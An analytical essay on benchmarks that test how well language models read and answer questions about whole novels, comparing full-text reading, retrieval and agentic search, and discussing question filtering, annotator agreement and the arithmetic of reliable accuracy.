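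A question writer working from a summary has an advantage over the model taking the test, because the summary may state outright that two events are connected, while the model has to find the connection in the novel. Automatic methods that don't use summaries usually work from isolated passages, so they tend to produce questions that can be answered from a single passage.

The first round produced 11,584 questions, and three filters removed nine out of ten:

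- A model with web search looked up each answer, and the researchers kept only those it could confirm.
- They counted Google results for each question's keywords and dropped the most obscure. One casualty asked which direction travelers must take for the longer but easier route between two places in William Morris's *The Roots of the Mountains*. A survivor, about Wilkie Collins's *The Law and the Lady*, asks why the defense could not prove that Sara Macallan intended to obtain arsenic.
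- They put every remaining question to GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without the book. If any of the four answered correctly, the question was out. Most of the losses happened here.

The first two filters favor parts of a plot important enough to be documented in an encyclopedia, and the last removes those so well documented that a model has memorized them. The remaining questions include some about motives, as the arsenic question shows, provided that the answer fits into a short phrase. A question about why Tom Arden lies in *The Lock-Keeper* would fit this format because the answer could be "to hide his daughter from her husband", but a question about how his feelings toward Inspector Keel change would not.

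Du and colleagues tested 12 models with full-text reading, simple retrieval of the three 512-token passages closest to the question, and agentic retrieval with up to eight such searches. The table shows some of the results. The last column covers only the books that fit in the model's context window.

| Model | Context window | Simple retrieval | Agentic retrieval | Full text, all books | Full text, books that fit |
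|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 million | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | 1 million | 47.1% | 53.6% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 million | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 (reasoning) | 200,000 | 47.6% | 64.8% | 13.9% | 74.3% |
| o1 | 200,000 | 51.4% | 61.1% | 14.5% | 51.7% |

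### What the 79.6% means

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best full-text score, 79.6%. The implied error rate of one in five needs some adjusting before it can be used as an estimate of how often a leading model of 2025 got questions about a novel wrong.

The memory filter makes the test harder than a normal set of questions about the same books. Suppose a model can answer 600 of 1,000 questions without the book. If researchers delete those and the model answers 80% of the other 400 by reading, it scores 80%, but it would have scored about 92% on all 1,000 with the book supplied. The 80% figure is the better measure of reading. But some of the 600 answers were probably easy guesses rather than memories, and similar questions about a new novel would be easy too. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on an unfamiliar book could therefore be somewhat above 79.6%, if the questions were otherwise similar.

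The filter also misses some questions that models can answer without the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the four models that screened the questions, so it had already failed every remaining question once without the book. When the researchers repeated the closed-book test on the final set, it got 10.4% right, probably because its answers vary from run to run. The model o1, which took no part in the screening, got 11.7%. These scores are too low for memory to explain a score near 80%.

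The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found that five were not fully correct. At that rate, a perfect reader would lose up to 5 points, and Gemini's score would correspond to about 84% on the sound questions. With a sample of 100, the true share of faulty questions could be anywhere from 2% to 11%. One of the two sample questions in the paper is about Toad escaping his pursuers with an engine driver's help, which the paper attributes to *Oliver Twist* instead of *The Wind in the Willows*. If the test itself contains the same mix-up, a model could not find the answer in *Oliver Twist*.

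Du and colleagues also marked a model wrong on every question about a book that was too long for it. This rule did not affect Gemini 2.5 Pro, since all 103 novels fit in its window, but it greatly exaggerates the gap between Gemini and other models. Claude Opus 4 scored 13.9% on the full set and 74.3% on the books that fit in its window, which are the shorter ones and account for less than a fifth of the questions.

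Some of the remaining errors come from formatting rather than misreading. The researchers told each model to mark its final answer in a fixed way, and o1 failed to do so on 31% of the full-text questions. About three quarters of the answers that the software could find were right. Failing to follow a one-line instruction after a long book is somewhat concerning, but it would not affect someone who simply asked o1 about the plot.

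After all these adjustments, a leading model from mid-2025 still got roughly one in six valid questions wrong, so it scored well on average but was well short of reliable.

### Full text against retrieval

Du and colleagues found that, with simple retrieval, 12 models of widely varying ability all scored between 43% and 53%. On two thirds of the questions, either every model was right or every model was wrong. This is what one would expect if getting the right answer depends on whether the three retrieved passages contain it, rather than on the model's ability.

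Agentic retrieval removed much of this limit. Of the questions that every model had missed under simple retrieval, 73% were now solved by at least one model. The scores also spread out, ranging from 40% to 65%, because they now depended on how well each model decided what to search for next and when to stop.

Stopping too early is costly, and Du and colleagues explain why with a little algebra. Suppose that after each search a model gives the right answer with probability *a*, gives a wrong answer with probability *e*, and otherwise searches again. If the rounds are independent and there is no limit on them, its final accuracy is

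*a* + (1 − *a* − *e*)*a* + (1 − *a* − *e*)²*a* + … = *a* / (*a* + *e*)

If two models search until they give an answer, and each has a 30% chance of finding the right one in any round, their final scores depend on how often they answer wrongly. A model that answers wrongly in 10% of rounds ends up at 75%, while one that does so in 30% of rounds ends up at 50%. With a single search, both would score 30%. The real results fit this fairly well, as models that gave fewer wrong answers under simple retrieval tended to do better when they could keep searching.

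The models with the largest context windows, apart from GPT-4.1 mini, still scored higher when they read the full text than when they searched it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19 points higher with the whole book than with eight searches, and GPT-4.1 scored 14 points higher. Claude Opus 4 also did better with the full text on books that fit in its window. However, the searches were basic, and an agent that ran more searches or had better tools might have closed some of the gap.

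Ou and Lapata tried to build a better-equipped one. Their system divides a novel into scenes and has a model write a title, a synopsis and a note on the significance of each. From these it builds an outline that runs from broad storylines down to particular threads. To answer a question, the model looks at the outline, picks a thread, reads the scenes that best match it, and repeats this up to ten times. With the larger of two Qwen3 models, the system beat full-text reading on all three sets:

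| Question set | Full text, cut to fit the window | Outline and repeated searches |
|---|---|---|
| NovelQA | 51.8% | 60.3% |
| LiteraryQA | 60.2% | 69.2% |
| DetectiveQA | 33.7% | 40.3% |

This doesn't contradict SagaScale, because Qwen3 is much weaker at reading long texts than Gemini 2.5 Pro and so has more to gain from not having to read them. The outline also helped less on questions that need several pieces of evidence, where readers might most want help. The smaller Qwen3 model correctly answered only 30% of these in NovelQA, no better than a rival system without the outline, compared with 66% of questions that need one piece. The low scores on DetectiveQA, which covers clues, motives and timelines in mysteries, are a reason to doubt that such a system could solve *The Lock-Keeper*.

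The choice of method may matter less for other kinds of document. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that included long financial reports, legal cases and academic papers. The software frequently condensed the work so far and deleted the rest, with little or no loss of accuracy. But the question sets were not about novels, which seldom have the kind of headings that show a reader of a financial report where to look.

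### When the model gets the right chapters

If full text beats simple retrieval because the search misses relevant passages, a model should do best when given exactly the right pages. In July 2026, *Narrative World Model* (Saifullah, Kornmaier et al.) tested this with Claude Opus 4.8. The team wrote 176 questions about five unnamed serialized books from the fiction company Pocket FM. Each book has 50 chapters, and each question requires information from at least two of them. One question asks what a character named Sable first thinks he has found in a starless sea, and what it turns out to be. He takes it for a small stone platform, but chapters later low tide reveals the neck of a colossal headless statue.

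| What Claude Opus 4.8 received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The chapters that contain the answer | 100% |
| Extracts chosen by the researchers' own system | 89.8% |
| Every chapter up to that point in the story | 85.2% |
| Passages from ordinary retrieval | 17.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the right chapters, answered 175 of the 176 correctly.

The two extreme results exaggerate the difference between ordinary retrieval and supplying the right chapters. The researchers had discarded any question that a single retrieved passage could answer, which biased the set against ordinary retrieval. They also limited retrieved text to 12,000 characters, roughly 2,000 words, but allowed up to 60,000 characters when supplying the right chapters. Ordinary retrieval scored 31% on a public set of questions about 12 old novels that had not been filtered this way.

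The 100% score is partly circular because Claude Opus 4.8 had checked the draft questions against the relevant passages. The researchers dropped or flagged those it judged wrong, so it was bound to do well on the rest. The marking was also generous, as an answer passed if it covered half of the important words in the answer key. Gemini's result is more independent because Gemini had no part in the checking, but it faced the same screened questions and the same marking.

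These objections apply much less to the comparison between the right chapters and all the chapters. The questions, model and marking rule were the same, but when given all the chapters, Claude Opus 4.8 got 26 questions wrong that it had answered correctly from the right chapters alone. The full input was typically about 80,000 tokens, well under the length of an ordinary novel. Yet on OpenAI's GraphWalks test, the same model found nearly every link to a given string in 256,000 tokens. So the weakness Chroma found in 2025, that models did worse when the answer was worded differently from the question, probably remained in mid-2026.

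Whoever selects the right chapters does part of the reader's work, as with the shortened stories in Fiction.liveBench, and for some questions it is the hardest part. It is therefore too simple to say that the model can reason and fails only at searching.

Other tests show errors that have little to do with length. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 1,500 tasks with documents of many kinds, from news and laws to computer code. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.5 out of 100 on documents of about 8,000 tokens, the length of a long short story, and 71.8 on documents 32 times longer. It therefore lost most of its points even on the short documents. Its accuracy on SagaScale also stayed about the same however long the book was. In *LongBench Pro*, the leading models scored 7 to 11 points lower when a task required combining evidence from all over a document than when the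 evidence was in one place.

Much of the apparent disagreement between LongBench Pro and Narrative World Model about where errors arise comes from how the researchers chose their questions. Saifullah and colleagues kept questions that a strong model could confirm from a few passages, so a model could fail almost only by missing those passages. Chen and colleagues looked for tasks that at least one leading model had got wrong, which favors hard inferences. A fair set of questions about a novel would contain both kinds. Many questions have a clear answer once the relevant pages are side by side, and when models of 2025 and 2026 got these wrong, it was mostly because they did not bring those pages together.

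### Results from late 2026

The newest results on these question sets come from Zhang, Hwang and colleagues in *MEMENTO* (November 2026). They used four sets to test GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.3, a leading open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to search books and keep notes. The models were given no answer options, and another model marked their answers.

| Model and method | LiteraryQA | NovelHopQA | NovelQA | SagaScale (37 questions) |
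|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, full text | 76.6% | 75.8% | 71.9% | 75.7% |
| GLM-5.3, agentic retrieval | 71.2% | 43.4% | 72.1% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.5, full text | 51.0% | 54.0% | 67.0% | 51.4% |
| GPT-5.5, agentic retrieval | 10.0% | 9.0% | 19.2% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained, agentic retrieval | 70.2% | 72.8% | 64.9% | 70.3% |

The GPT-5.5 agent's scores can't reflect how well it reads. The system relied on the model writing notes before its context filled up, and GPT-5.5 never wrote any, so it probably kept losing what it had found. Its full-text scores are also doubtful evidence of how well it understands novels. On LiteraryQA it did worse than the older Qwen3 model did in Ou and Lapata's study, though that study used different judges and a different selection of questions. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 at most 100 questions per set and a context window of 232,000 tokens,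 which is too small for the longest books.

GLM-5.3's scores are more informative. With the full text, it got 72% on NovelQA, against 54% for the best model when the test came out. With agentic retrieval, it got 92% on SagaScale, the highest score for free-form answers on any of these sets. But that is 34 right answers out of 37, against 28 with the full text, and on so few questions the difference could be partly luck. The retrieval system also let the model try again when it was unsure of an answer, which the agents in the original SagaScale study could not do. On NovelHopQA, full-text reading beat retrieval by a wider margin.

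The small model's success raises a doubt about the question sets. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on NovelHopQA from 29% to 73%, far above that of the GLM-5.3 agent, which is roughly a hundred times larger. But Qwen3-8B was trained on questions from the same set, though about other books. On NovelQA, which was not used in training, it gained less and scored 7 points below GLM-5.3. It surely learned how to search and take notes, but it may also have learned what sort of answer is marked correct. A model without that training can lose marks for a reasonable answer in a different form.

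These results leave out the strongest current models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which would probably score higher. It is hard to guess how much higher, because nobody knows how much room for improvement is left. If GLM-5.3 misses 28% of NovelQA's questions, some of those misses are misreadings, some are fair answers that don't match a short answer key, and some are errors in the key. Telling these apart requires a person who knows the book, and NoCha and PRELUDE both rely on such readers.

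## Tests written or judged by people who read the books

Someone who has just finished a novel knows how it ends and which early remarks turned out to matter, so they can ask questions that draw on the whole story. They can also judge answers that an answer key doesn't cover. A question writer working from an encyclopedia page, like the model Du and colleagues used to write SagaScale's questions, has much less information about the story. Paying people to read 400 pages for a test is expensive. It costs less to find people who have already read a recent novel for pleasure and pay them only to write questions or mark answers.

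The novels should be recent because models can recognize old ones even when the names in them are changed. InfiniteBench changes names in its novels, but *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo could still identify the novels from excerpts and tell which names had been changed. In *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly answered 77% of about 100 four-option InfiniteBench questions without being given any of the novels' text.

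### True and false claims about 67 books

Karpinska and colleagues built NoCha, short for "a novel challenge", from 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books. Four of the books are classics, and the rest came out in 2023 or 2024. The books average 98,500 words. The 23 annotators, 18 of them hired online, picked books they had read. For each pair, they wrote a true claim and then a false one about the same event or character, so that confirming one refutes the other. In about 30% of the pairs, a model had written one of the two claims. Two of the researchers then reviewed every pair and settled any that looked subjective or wrong.

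The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, explains its reasoning, and answers "true" or "false". It gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly. Guessing therefore scores 25%, and a model that always answers "true" gets half the claims right but none of the pairs.

The project page for NoCha has an example from *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy mystery. Someone has found what looks like a reagents key, which opens a certain kind of portal, in a wooden chest belonging to a character named Rona. Nusis, who has the specialist skills of an Apoth, tries to work out which kind of portal it opens. The true claim says she can't, and the false claim says she can. The reader who explained the pair pointed out that the object is actually the cure for a poison called dappleglass, so there is no portal to identify. A model could find the passage where Nusis is stuck, but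 ruling out that she ever succeeds requires working out what the object really is.

One model marked the true claim as false on the grounds that the key had not come from Rona's chest. The false claim includes the same detail, but the model did not dispute it there. It correctly marked that claim as false, so it would have passed a test that used only the false claim.

To get a human baseline, the researchers hired a second reader for each of six books. These readers agreed with 148 of 152 labels, or 97.4%. This is accuracy on single claims, so comparing it with a model's pair accuracy is misleading. If the claims formed 76 complete pairs, the readers' pair accuracy was between 95% and 97%, depending on whether the four disagreements fell in four pairs or two.

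GPT-4o had the best result when the test launched, judging both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs. It got 77% of single claims right, so it made about nine times as many errors as the second readers. However, it was tested only on books that fit in its 128,000-token window. Claude 3 Opus got 49.4% of pairs right and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1%, but Gemini refused to answer almost half the time, probably because the books were in copyright. None of the five models with downloadable weights did better than guessing.

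### Where the models of 2024 went wrong

For each of 121 pairs, the researchers asked annotators how much of the book a reader would need in order to check the pair. They also sorted the books by genre. The table gives the combined pair accuracy of the six closed models.

| Pairs | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| One or two sentences are enough | 59.8% |
| A longer passage is enough | 47.6% |
| The whole book is needed | 41.6% |
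| Historical fiction | 56.4% |
| Contemporary fiction | 46.8% |
| Speculative fiction | 38.8% |

Almost half of the 121 pairs needed the whole book, a much larger share than in most question sets, and the models did worst on these. They also failed on 40% of the pairs that a sentence or two could settle, though there were only 15 of these. That failure rate is surprising because some of the same models found planted sentences almost every time.

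Karpinska and colleagues suggest that speculative fiction is harder because the author makes up the rules of the world, so a model can rely less on what it already knows. The speculative books were also the longest, but length doesn't explain the pattern well, because the historical books were easier than the contemporary ones despite being longer. Annotators may just have written harder claims about the speculative books.

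Some of the errors came from length. The set includes four collections of short stories, so the researchers could ask about a story while supplying either that story or the whole collection. Claude 3 Opus scored as much as 44.5 points lower with the whole collection, while the Gemini models' scores changed little. All the models made mistakes even with the single story, which averaged about 21,000 tokens by one count, so better search would not have fixed everything. Search still did surprisingly well. GPT-4o got 49.7% of all 1,001 pairs right when it received only the 50 excerpts that best matched the words of the claim, about a sixth of a typical book.

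One question Gemini 1.5 Pro got wrong was whether Emily Sparrow, in the mystery *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, was pregnant with John's child. For much of the book, the father could be either of two men. Late in the story, John tells the heroine that he is her grandfather. Her mother was Emily's baby, so he must be the father. Gemini answered that the book never states who the father was. This is the same kind of question as whether Tom Arden's television had power.

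Three of the researchers also checked the explanations that came with correct answers, using seven books they had read. They found errors in 17% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations, 22% of GPT-4o's and 66% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. In one case, GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim that a woman named Grace called Levi to help her get rid of a body, when she had in fact called his brother. But the sentence it quoted as support, about the brother choking her, appears nowhere in the book.

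### Later scores on NoCha

*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that the top score had risen to 67.4% by February 2025, achieved by OpenAI's o1-preview. If errors fall about evenly on true and false claims, the model got roughly 82% of single claims right, still well below the second readers. o1-preview is now two years old, so its score is a poor guide to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

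Pham and colleagues tested whether models could write claims in place of readers. They first gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet whole books and asked it for pairs of claims, one true and one false. Only 27% of the claims they checked were free of errors. Sometimes the "false" claim wasn't false. In one about *Anne of the Island*, Anne turns down three proposals because she doesn't love any of the men. That is partly right, because she does love one of them, Gilbert Blythe, but hasn't realized it yet. The error-free share rose to 83% when Claude worked from chapter outlines and a summary instead of the full text.

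Pham and colleagues then trained small models on 16,000 of these outline-based claims. Llama 3.1 8B went from 28% to 76% on new claims of the same kind, but only from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha. Their explanation is that people who have read the book ask about details that an outline omits, and training on outlines doesn't prepare a model for that. This is good evidence that questions from readers are harder than questions from summaries, at least for small models.

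*ClueWeaver* (August 2026) uses NoCha, but its results can't be compared with the 67.4%. It marks each answer separately, so random guessing would get 50% instead of 25%. The models that received the most text, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano, got at most 127,000 tokens of a book, and neither is a flagship model.

In August 2025, Yu and colleagues wrote that language models had "largely conquered" the public part of NoCha. The public part is a sample of claims about old classics, because copyright prevents the researchers from releasing the rest. Yu and colleagues' best result on it came from GPT-4o, which judged 80.2% of single claims correctly without being given the books, against 97% for people. When given passages from the books, it scored 73.8%. These figures show that GPT-4o remembered some famous novels fairly well, but they don't measure performance on the private claims about recent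 books.

### An invented past for a character

Yu and colleagues asked new questions about old novels so that their test, PRELUDE, wouldn't keep needing newer books. A model reads a short invented episode from a character's life before the story begins and decides whether it is consistent with the novel. GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 generated the episodes for the test, so no study guide covers them.

In one invented episode, the abbé Faria, the old prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, goes to Goa as a Jesuit and secretly studies an ancient Indian medical text, which becomes the basis of his later expertise in poisons. The annotators marked this as a contradiction because, in their view, Faria never shows such expertise in the novel and doesn't speak Hindi. A reader has to consider everything Faria does and notice what is missing, because no single page refutes the episode. The question of whether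 anyone besides Inspector Keel ever learns what the widow did requires similar reading.

The test has 795 episodes about 40 characters from 13 books, including *Rebecca*, Jo Nesbø's *The Redeemer* and several Chinese novels. Four annotators, each working on books they had read more than once, spent about 10 minutes on each episode. They judged 434 episodes consistent with the book and 361 contradictory. One detail in the book was enough to decide only 94 cases, so Yu and colleagues say 88% need evidence from several places.

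Three other people who knew the books then answered 100 of the items. Their F1 score, averaged over the two labels, was 81.7. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 65.1 on the full set, and the best model score on the same 100 items was 65.0. In plain accuracy, the people got 82% and Gemini got 69%. With so few items, chance could move either figure by 8 or 9 points.

The gap is much wider when a correct answer must also have sound reasoning. The table covers the 100 items. Its reasoning column comes from each system's best run, which the researchers checked by hand.

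| Who answered | What they had of the book | Correct answer | Correct answer and sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | The whole book | 82% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nothing | 69% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Nothing | 65% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20,000 tokens of passages | 66% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 20,000 tokens of passages | 66% | 47% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Web search | 63% | 51% |

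People almost always gave good reasons for their correct answers, but the models often did not. In one episode, set before *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, the warrior Taishi Ci rescues the officer Wu Anguo, who gives him a famous treatise on strategy. The model correctly called this a contradiction, but it reasoned that Wu Anguo couldn't have served at Beihai because he appears only at a battle elsewhere. In fact, he fought in that battle on Beihai's side. The annotators called the episode a contradiction because the novel presents both men as fighters with no interest in strategy. With only two possible answers, a model can often be right by accident, so the reasoning column is a better measure of understanding.

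### The models never had the whole book

PRELUDE is weak evidence about how well models read books, because no model was given a whole book. Gemini scored 65.1 when it was given the task rules, five worked examples and the invented episode, but no text from the novel, so it had to rely on its training. In the other main condition, models received 40 retrieved passages of 500 tokens each, about 5% of the average 408,000-token book. The people had the books and looked things up as they worked.

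With no text, most of the models answered "consistent" too often, as expected when a model can't recall the contradicting part of the book. With passages, they made the opposite error and rejected episodes over minor details. In one example, the mother of a man named Murong Bo urges him on her deathbed to carry on his family's feud with the ruling house. This fits the novel, where a flashback shows her raising him harshly to restore the family's dynasty. One model judged the episode correctly from memory but incorrectly after reading the passages, because the most prominent passage described the ambition as passing from father to son.

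The passages raised GPT-4o's score from 57.8 to 62.9 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 65.1 to 60.7. Yu and colleagues take the drop as a sign that strong models still reason poorly over long texts. A simpler explanation is that 40 passages out of context are a bad substitute for a book. Du and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on novels with the full text than with searches, and its context window could have held more than two PRELUDE books of average length. Yu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with more passages and found that its score fell beyond about 20,000 tokens. This supports their view, but GPT-4o is an older and weaker model.

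PRELUDE is therefore evidence only that, in mid-2025, models could not reliably reason about a character from memory or from scattered excerpts, and that their correct answers often rested on bad reasoning. It leaves open how well a leading model would do if given the whole novel.

### Readers check a summary

True-or-false questions reveal much of the answer. Suppose a NoCha annotator wrote the claim "Arden lies to Inspector Keel to hide his daughter and grandson from her husband". The claim already contains the explanation, and the model only has to check it. If a person asks "Why did Arden lie?", the model has to find the explanation itself. Tests of summaries are closer to this second kind of question, because the model has to decide what happened and why.

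*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) had five models summarize 26 novels from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 then split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and 14 people who had read the books judged each one. Readers spent about 11 hours per book on its five summaries and could consult the text throughout.

| Model | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
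| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

Readers fully accepted 91% of the claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries. Each summary contained about 23 claims, so a typical one had two that a reader would not fully accept. The comparison between models is a little unfair because Claude could take in most of these novels whole, whereas GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral summarized pieces of about 2,000 tokens and then merged the results.

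A model can leave out of a summary whatever it failed to follow, which probably explains why Claude 3 Opus did so much better here than on NoCha, where readers chose what to test. Kim and colleagues found that all the models left out important events, details and themes, and that even the best ones gave too much space to the end of the book.

Most of the false claims were about events or about the state of a character or relationship. Half of them took indirect reasoning to refute. For example, in one summary Roman Kitt's father presses him to join the family business, but in the book his father bribes people so that Roman can have the job he dreams of. A model trained on many stories about rich fathers could easily make that mistake.

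The researchers also tried to replace the readers with a model. Claude 3 Opus, given an entire book and one claim, was the best automatic marker, but its F1 score for spotting unfaithful claims was only 58. These results are dated, as every model in the study is more than two years old, but they still explain why results on free-form answers are so scarce. Marking the 130 summaries cost $5,200, and someone has to repeat the work for each new model.

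### What models and people consider important

Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, study much newer models but a different question. They took Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 out-of-copyright novels and had nine models write their own, sometimes from the full text and sometimes from only the title and author. Another model then matched each sentence of each summary to the chapters it describes, which shows the parts of the book that each summary includes.

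The largest models' summaries are fairly similar to those people write. Wikipedia's summaries skip 22% of chapters, GPT-5.4's skip 17%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's skip 24%, while summaries by Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, skip 43%. The clearest difference is that most models give more weight to endings. On a scale where 0 is the start of the novel and 1 is the end, the average position of the material covered is 0.54 for people and 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. That shift is small, but GPT-5.4's coverage also spikes visibly in the last part of the book. Oddly, models given the full text favor the ending more than models working from memory.

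Hicke and colleagues read this as a sign that models engage with long stories differently from people, and possibly less well. The difference is plausible, but it doesn't follow that models do worse, because the researchers did not check whether the summaries were accurate. A summary of *The Lock-Keeper* that spent a third of its length on the widow, the glove and the canal would be weighted toward the ending but still sensible. Wikipedia's editors also follow the site's rules for plot summaries, so their choices aren't simply those of ordinary readers.

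The measurement is also somewhat noisy. Two experts matched summary sentences to chapters for four novels, and they agreed well but not perfectly. The model that did the matching for the whole study reached an F1 score of 80 against the experts' final version. With that much error, a gap of a few percentage points in skipped chapters is weak evidence of a real difference.

A system can also summarize a novel well and still answer questions about it badly. Nearly any writer, human or machine, would leave the grocer's freezer out of a summary of *The Lock-Keeper*, but the answer to the question about Arden's alibi depends on it.

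### Beyond the literal text

Marcus wanted answers that go beyond what a book states outright, and NoCha does contain questions that require them. In Nora Roberts's *Inheritance*, the ghost of a woman named Clover haunts a manor and plays music to cheer up her granddaughter. One true claim calls her benevolent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked it false, saying that the text never explicitly states that she is "entirely benevolent". The claim did not include the word "entirely", and Clover's kindness is obvious to any ordinary reader from what she does. This is almost exactly the failure Marcus described. The instruction to answer "false" if any part of a claim was false may have made it worse.

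Other answers are harder to mark wrong. A summary in FABLES says that Juniper Song feels admiration, intimidation and self-doubt when she meets the writer Athena Liu. The annotator rejected this because nothing in the book shows that Juniper admires Athena. But envy and admiration often go together, and another reader might well accept the claim. Kim and colleagues classed 7% of the unfaithful claims as subjective in this way. They gave each summary to only one reader, so one person's opinion usually decided whether a claim counted as faithful.

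PRELUDE has more of these cases. A second episode about Faria has him enter the University of Bologna at 12 and amaze scholars by deciphering an alchemist's manuscript. The novel never mentions this either, but the annotators accepted it because Faria is a learned man. It is not obvious why a talent for ciphers fits him but knowledge of Indian medicine does not. The annotators could not agree about a monk whose invented past would make him about 120 years old, in a novel where several characters fight well past 100.

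The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78. Kappa corrects the observed rate of agreement *p*ₒ for the rate *p*ₑ that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

PRELUDE's labels split 55% to 45%, so two people answering at random in those proportions would agree about half the time. If the researchers calculated kappa on the two final labels, a value of 0.78 means that annotators disagreed on about 11% of episodes, even though they knew the books well and had a flowchart and written rules to follow.

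One of those rules required annotators to treat whatever a character says as true unless the novel later exposes it as a lie, which makes the test easier to mark but less like ordinary reading. Nobody in *The Lock-Keeper* challenges Arden's alibi, so a model that correctly answered that it was false could lose a mark.

Readers' agreement seems to depend on how far a question goes beyond the text. On NoCha, where the researchers had removed subjective claims, a second reader disagreed with fewer than 3% of the labels. A judge can fairly require a system to get nearly all such questions right, but that standard would make no sense for PRELUDE, where three people who knew the books got 18 of 100 wrong. Most of those mistakes were oversights due to fatigue or faulty memory, which a machine might avoid, but the rest arose because the readers understood the character differently.

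## How far average accuracy is from reliable answering

An average score hides two kinds of unreliability. A model that answers 98% of questions about a novel correctly will probably make at least one mistake in 50 questions, and it may give different answers when asked the same question twice.

### What to measure

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) defines a model as reliable on a kind of task if it always or nearly always answers clear questions correctly. The simplest measure of this is the error rate, the share of questions the model gets wrong.

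An error rate from a single run doesn't measure how consistently a model answers. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows two terms for consistency from psychological testing. Test-retest reliability is whether a model gives the same answer when a tester repeats a question word for word. Parallel-forms reliability is whether it gives the same answer when irrelevant details, such as the wording, change.

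*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that wrongly answers on every run that Tom Arden spent the evening watching television therefore scores 1 for consistency.

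Inconsistent errors are easier to fix than consistent ones. If a model answers a question correctly on 80% of tries, and the tries are independent, the most common answer out of five will be right about 94% of the time. Asking again doesn't help if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

A reliable system also has to identify questions that the book doesn't answer. If *The Lock-Keeper* never names Arden's late wife, the right answer to a question about her name is that the book doesn't give it. Question sets on novels seldom test this. Du and colleagues let models answer "NONE" when the retrieved passages were not enough to answer a question, but they wrote every question to have an answer in the book. SQuAD 2.0, a test built on short encyclopedia passages, does include unanswerable questions, but Vendrow and colleagues found that many of them, such as "What isn't the gender income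 inequality in Bahrain?", were ambiguous or made no sense.

Good unanswerable questions are hard to write for a novel because the question writer must be sure the answer appears nowhere in its 400 pages. A fair test also needs questions whose answers the novelist only implies. Otherwise a model could do well by calling a question unanswerable whenever it finds no explicit answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro made that mistake when asked about the father of Emily Sparrow's baby.

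### The arithmetic of a perfect score

If a model answers each question correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance that it answers *n* questions without a mistake is *p*ⁿ. At 98% per question, the chance of answering all 50 of 50 questions correctly is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

| Accuracy per question | Average mistakes in 50 | Chance of no mistakes | Chance of two or fewer |
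|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% | 54% |
| 98% | 1 | 36% | 92% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% | almost 100% |

A model needs to be correct on about 99.9% of questions to have a 95% chance of answering all 50 correctly. Requiring a perfect score is a very strict reading of "reliably". A judge who allowed two mistakes would pass a model with 98% accuracy about nine times out of ten, but would also pass a model with 95% accuracy about half the time. No pass mark on a 50-question test would reliably pass the 98% model and fail the 95% model.

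A perfect score also gives an upper limit on the plausible error rate. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* correct answers in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing none doesn't prove a drug has none. A perfect score on 50 questions therefore rules out only error rates above about 6%. To show an error rate below 1%, a model needs about 300 correct answers in a row, or about 475 answers with a single mistake.

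### One misreading can cause several wrong answers

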